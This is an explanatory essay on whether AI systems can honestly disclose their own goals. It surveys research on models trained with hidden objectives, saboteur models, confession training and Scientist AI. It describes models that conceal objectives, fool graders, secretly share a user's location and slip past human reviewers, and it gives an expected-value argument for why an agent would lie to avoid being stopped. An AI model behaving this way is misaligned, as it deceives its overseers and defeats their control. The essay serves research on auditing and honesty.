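A seedling bends towards light from any side because the cells on its shaded side grow longer. The seedling contains no description of light as something to reach, though anyone watching could say that it is trying to reach the light.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) also defines a model's objective by how the model behaves. A model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it in a wide variety of situations, including ones it never met in training. The definition doesn't require the model to represent the objective. A network could have thousands of small tendencies that together push towards one result, without any part of it recording what that result is. It could act on those tendencies without working out what they add up to, but it would have to work that out to report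 the goal.

A system can sometimes give a rough description of its own goals. GPT-4o, for example, could describe preferences it had learned only from examples of choices, though its reports were often wrong. Plans may be easier to report than goals, because a system that works through a plan step by step has to keep track of the steps. But it could describe every step accurately and still be unable to state the plan's goal.

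### Answers that overseers can rarely check

People can check a navigation system's report about a bridge by driving there, but they can't check its report about its own goal in the same way. The developers know what behaviour they rewarded, but several goals can lead to that behaviour. For example, a system that aims to get drivers home quickly and one that aims for high ratings from drivers may recommend the same routes for years.

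Behaviour can leave a great deal open even if an agent always does what it believes is best, as Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show with a medical example. An AI system has learned exactly how often two treatments work for its usual patients, which in their equations is 40 percent for treatment A and 60 percent for treatment B. It then meets patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two different models of the disease fit everything the system has done and seen so far:

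| | Treatment A works | Treatment B works |
|---|---|---|
| Usual patients, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the drug, under one model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the drug, under the other model | 80% | 40% |

Nobody can tell from the records which model the system has learned, so nobody can predict which treatment it will choose for the new patients. Bellot and colleagues also prove that observers can't infer from behaviour alone whether an AI system considers its own decisions fair or harmful.

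The overseer could settle the medical question by giving the system a made-up patient who takes the drug. It is much harder to test what the system would do with a real opportunity to escape its developers' control, because a capable system might recognise a staged opportunity.

Correct training labels for questions about goals are therefore scarce, and developers can easily produce wrong ones. Developers who believe that their system only wants to help people will reward it for saying so, even if they are wrong. A reporter that states whatever the developers believe about the system's goals would match all of their labels, just as the human simulator matches people's labels about the diamond.

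### A project worth 10

Suppose an agent values finishing a project at 10 and cares about nothing else. If it keeps the project secret, it is sure to finish. If it tells the overseer, it expects a 60 percent chance that the overseer will stop it. An honest answer therefore lowers its expected value from 10 to 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the overseer asks about tomorrow's weather instead, the agent finishes the project whatever it says, so an honest answer doesn't change its expected value.

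More generally, suppose the project is worth V, and the agent expects the overseer to stop it with probability *p* if it discloses the project and probability *q* if it lies. Honesty then costs the agent

V(*p* − *q*).

If the overseer catches one lie in five and stops every liar it catches, *q* is 0.2 and the cost of honesty falls from 6 to 4. If liars are as likely to be stopped as honest agents, the cost is zero. The overseer can therefore lower the cost by catching more lies or by reacting less harshly to admissions. But an overseer that promises never to act on an admission loses much of the reason for asking.

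How much an honest answer sets back an agent's goals depends on what the overseer will do with the answer, not on the topic. The agent has a reason to lie even about the weather if the overseer would cancel its project because of rain. It loses nothing by disclosing a project that the overseer would have approved.

The agent may also value honesty itself. If it values an honest answer at 7, disclosure is worth 4 + 7 = 11 to it, more than the 10 it expects from lying. So whether the sixth premise fails depends partly on how likely a capable system is to care about honesty or to have goals compatible with it.

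### An estimate of how many systems would be honest

*How likely is a random AGI to be honest?*, an online forum post, attempts a rough calculation. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as versatile as a person. In the post's scenario, developers train many different models to predict how people would answer questions, and keep the ones that do well. They then use these models for important questions, with a method that works as long as at least one model keeps answering well.

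In the worst case, every model is an agent with its own goals. Such an agent might answer honestly while the questions are unimportant, then lie once people start acting on its answers. The developers need enough models that at least one has a goal compatible with answering honestly every time.

The post estimates how rare such a model is from the share of an agent's concepts that honesty would take up. Its guesses are that 10 percent of human concepts are social, 5 percent of social concepts are about cooperation, and 5 percent of cooperation concepts are about honesty, which makes honesty 1/4,000 of human concepts. If human concepts are 3 percent of an AI system's concepts, honesty makes up about 1/133,000 of the total.

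At that rate, developers would need about 400,000 models to have a 95 percent chance of including an honest one. A simple method would be to ask a person whenever the models disagree and discard the models that were wrong. Each question would eliminate at least one model, so this might take up to 400,000 human answers. The post tentatively concludes that the rarity of honest models is not a fundamental obstacle for developers willing to gather millions of data points from people.

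The post says many of its numbers are made up. If each of the four percentages were off by a factor of three in the same direction, the answer would be off by a factor of 81, so it could be anywhere from about 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 11 million. A more basic problem is that training doesn't choose goals at random from a list of concepts. A concept that takes up very little of a system's vocabulary could still become its main goal because developers rewarded it, and one that takes up a lot might never become a goal.

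A reply to the post argues that honest systems might be simpler than dishonest ones. A malicious agent still has to work out the correct answer, because it needs correct answers to gain influence. An honest agent could do the same reasoning without then considering how the answer would serve some further goal. If every step of computation adds to the length of a model's description, as in some neural networks, the honest agent has a shorter description because it takes fewer steps.

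This is close to the original claim that honesty needs almost nothing extra, and it covers even systems that have something to hide. But the reply defines the correct answer as what a person would say if asked, and its writer doesn't think "honesty" is the right name for the aim. In the vault example, a system that gave only that answer would be a human simulator, which doesn't plot against the owner but can still mislead him.

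### Deception built from harmless habits

Developers could try to make honest reports more likely by training a system to avoid deceptive thoughts. Some alignment researchers doubt that this would keep working as the system became more capable. They imagine an AI system that sends instructions to a biology laboratory and has been trained to drop any thought about getting around human review. People read the instructions before the laboratory starts work, so long instructions cause delays.

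The system can't think about the people reading its instructions, but it can notice the delays, and it has general methods for getting around obstacles. It restates the problem as an abstract network, as it might for a problem about routing data, and searches for a solution. It finds that the delay is shorter if it waits for a certain weekday and sends a dozen small requests first. The system has found a way past its reviewers, although no single step looked deceptive.

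The argument is that a system's situation can make deception useful, whatever thoughts the system has learned to avoid. Anything good at solving problems may discover that usefulness indirectly. Developers can remove direct plans to deceive with little loss of ability, since few ordinary tasks require them. But they can't stop the system from looking at problems in new ways without making it worse at nearly everything. Deception could therefore seem to disappear in weaker systems and return in stronger ones.

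If the overseer asked this system why it had waited for that weekday, it could sincerely answer that the delays were shorter. To explain why they were shorter, it would have to think about human review, which it was trained not to do. Such training can therefore make an honest explanation harder to get.

Critics of the argument reply that a system could learn a more thorough aversion to deception. It could examine each plan from several angles, whatever the plan's form, to check whether it would mislead anyone. It would also reject any plan to search for loopholes. A system that wanted to be honest might even use its full intelligence to notice when a plan could mislead its overseers and to find clearer ways of communicating.

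Those who accept the argument say that nobody knows how to train such a desire reliably, because penalising deception also penalises getting caught, though they don't claim that it's impossible. Training the system to report its own reasoning faithfully is similarly difficult, since a system that understands its reasoning may still not care about reporting it. The laboratory story is invented, and its writer considers the details unlikely. It shows one way that training could fail, but doesn't show how often it would.

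Overseers can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. But OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Researchers can study self-disclosure by giving a model a goal, so that they already know the right answer. Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the objective of pleasing *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training in place of human judges.

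The researchers first trained the model on invented documents, which claimed that reward models have 52 strange preferences. One was for chocolate in recipes, even where it didn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these preferences. It also began to exploit the other five, and new ones described in a prompt. This suggests that it had learned the general objective, not just 47 separate habits.

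At first the model sometimes admitted its objective when asked, so concealment took extra work in this case. Marks and colleagues trained it to hide the objective, partly by making one of the 52 invented preferences a strong dislike of such admissions. They also included hostile questioning in its training.

Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model.

| Team | What it used | Found the objective | Total hours of work |
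|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model's internals and training data | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Conversations and training data | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations only | No | Over 70 |

The three successful teams all found the invented documents in the training data. The fourth team, which had no access to that data, identified fewer than 15 percent of the odd behaviours, though it could have learned about them from the model. The documents attributed the list of preferences to an Oxford study, and the model could describe that study and list all 52 preferences when asked about it. The model answered freely about the supposed facts and concealed only that it acted on them, just as the agent with the secret project would answer freely about the weather.

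Marks and colleagues also found that the model kept its preferences secret mostly when writing as the assistant. When they gave it an unfinished sentence about the assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4 percent of its continuations revealed crucial information about the preferences. When it wrote both sides of a conversation, the assistant revealed such information only 0.2 percent of the time. In 100 ordinary chats, an internal pattern linked to the preferences was active at 96 percent of the points where the assistant's reply begins. The model therefore seems to have represented its objective, though their definition doesn't require that.

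The test was artificially hard because the researchers had trained the model to keep its secret, which a real model might not do so consistently. It was also easier in one respect, because the training data stated the key facts outright, whereas a goal that emerged gradually from ordinary training might leave no such documents to find. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, have since released a similar model so that others can test their own methods on it.

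Audits take a lot of researchers' time, and as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out, it is hard to know whether they have caught everything. AI systems can do some of the work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor sorted all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's own summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because its evidence about the others got lost among thousands of transcripts. The researchers had not trained these models to hide what they were doing, so the result is weak evidence about a system that would lose something by being found out.

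### Training models to admit hidden objectives

Direct questions would take much less work than audits if models answered them honestly. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to encourage this by training GPT-4.1 to admit simple factual mistakes. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each in two conversations, one where the model answered correctly and one where it answered wrongly. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. None of the 770 short conversations mentioned hidden objectives.

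They then gave the model long tasks with secret instructions. In one task, it had to arrange a trip to a national park while sharing the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address, and it had to keep the second objective confidential. Afterwards, they asked it whether it had a hidden objective.

The original GPT-4.1 denied having secret instructions every time. The retrained model nearly always admitted it, and made a false admission in at most 1 percent of the cases where it had no secret instructions. The retrained model scored 0.98 and the original scored 0 on a scale that combines detecting real cases with avoiding false alarms, where 1 is perfect. In follow-up questions, the retrained model revealed between 28 and 100 percent of the details of its objective, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. Giving the retrained model an innocent cover story made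 no difference in three of the four tasks.

These results suggest that developers sometimes need very little data to overcome an instruction to lie. But the researchers had written the objective into the prompt, so the model only had to repeat it, and they already knew the right answer. The experiment therefore didn't test how hard it is to describe a goal or to check the description. In Anthropic's tests of honesty training, the hardest thing to make a model admit was a hidden goal it had learned in training.

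Li and colleagues' training also had little effect on how often the model completed its hidden objectives or escaped the monitoring program. An overseer who waits until the task is over to ask may get an honest confession only after the model has sent out the user's location. Asking earlier could prevent that, but then an honest answer might stop the model from completing its objective. The researchers did not test whether the model would still confess if it expected this.

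### Confessions about completed work

OpenAI's confession method also asks a model about its own conduct, but lets it keep any reward it earned by misbehaving. In the example of the agent and its project, this is like asking the agent only after it has finished and promising not to undo its work. The agent then loses almost nothing by admitting what it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) calls the method an early proof of concept for getting models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts.

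OpenAI's results on confessions are harder to interpret than those for hidden objectives. GPT-5 Thinking, the model OpenAI started from, confessed fairly well before any special training. When OpenAI's researchers examined its inaccurate confessions, they found none that left something out on purpose. The training improved the confessions, but perhaps by making them more thorough, since there was little deliberate dishonesty to remove.

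One experiment comes closer to testing honesty under pressure. The model had to write lines with a set number of words, and a weak grader sometimes accepted the wrong number. During training, the model learned to fool the grader, but it also came to admit nearly every wrong count in its confessions. Because the deception arose during training, it is more natural than deception prompted by a secret objective. But a program can count words, so an overseer could easily check these confessions.

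A system's confessions about completed work can help developers find faults in training. They are weaker evidence about a goal the system still expects to pursue, because a promise not to change past rewards does not protect its plans.

### Asking for predictions instead of goals

A system without an explicit goal may still be able to say how it will probably behave. Someone who has never heard of growth hormones can predict that a seedling will bend towards the window. Similarly, a language model might not know the overall effect of its tendencies but could still predict that it would recommend the tunnel.

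There is some evidence that models can learn to predict their own answers. Binder and colleagues trained models to do this and found that the models' confidence in their predictions was also well calibrated. An overseer could ask a navigation system which route it would recommend if the bridge and the tunnel took equally long, then give it that choice and compare its recommendation with its prediction.

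This removes the need to describe the goal and lets developers check many of the answers. It works less well for a long series of actions, since the models in those experiments could predict only short answers. It also fails where developers can't stage the situation convincingly. The medical AI could say which treatment it would give to patients on the drug, and its developers could test the answer with made-up cases, but they can't safely give a system a real chance to take over their servers.

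Asking a system to predict what it will do also doesn't remove its motive to lie. If the overseer reacts the same way, the agent that would lose 6 by disclosing its project would lose just as much by accurately predicting that it will carry the project out. Such a system would lose little by answering honestly only if the overseer reacted differently or the system no longer had a goal to protect.

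### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a system that has no such goal. The system, called *Scientist AI*, has two parts. A world model generates explanations for the data and estimates how probable each one is. An *inference machine* uses these explanations to estimate the probability of any answer to a question.

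"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" describes an agent as something that combines intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals. The Scientist AI it proposes would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and it could only output probabilities. In the formula for the cost of honesty, V would be zero, so the cost would be zero however the overseer reacted.

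Goals could still arise, because predictions can change the world. Suppose a forecast that a bank will fail makes customers withdraw their money, causing it to fail, while a forecast that it will survive keeps it open. Either forecast would be correct, so a system that could choose between them would be choosing whether the bank survived. Bengio and colleagues would instead ask how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody saw the forecast. They would also give the system no memory between questions, so that it could not gradually learn about its own situation.

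Bengio and colleagues consider it unlikely that training would produce an explanation of the data that contains a hidden agenda. Their method favours short explanations, and each extra bit of description halves an explanation's prior probability. Ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would probably take many more. This resembles the forum argument that an honest agent can be shorter than a malicious one. Plotting would also use computation that the system needs for its predictions. They say the question needs more research, and their guarantees hold only for a perfectly trained system, which real training can only approximate.

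A user could also turn the finished system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next to reach some goal and carrying out each answer. Bengio and colleagues propose that another copy of the system check questions and answers for danger, but they say technical measures alone would not be enough.

Even a system with no reason to hide anything needs a way to connect its beliefs to human words. Much of its data would be text written by people, some of it false. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that the system treat "someone wrote X" as the observation and "X is true" as one of several possible causes, alongside the writer's motives. For example, someone might write that the diamond is safe because it is safe, or because they want the owner to believe it is.

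Training would have to link the sentence "the diamond is safe" to the diamond actually being safe. Reading the sentence as "a careful person would believe the diamond is safe" explains much of the same writing, and explains it better where people have been fooled. A penalty on hidden agendas doesn't help separate these two meanings, because neither involves a goal.

Bengio and colleagues have some reason to expect translation to be easier than in the vault. Their system would state its explanations in ordinary or formal language, and they argue that short causal explanations tend to be understandable, as they are in human science. But they also expect the inference machine, a neural network, to give some answers that nobody can fully interpret. The owner would still need a reporter that translates to get an honest answer about the diamond.

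Building the system also costs money. The short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing model to estimate how much harm another system's actions might cause, and to block the dangerous ones. The long-term plan is to train a new system from scratch. Bengio and colleagues say such a guard must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. The guard would lose nothing by answering honestly, but its developers would have to pay for a second system at least as capable as the first.
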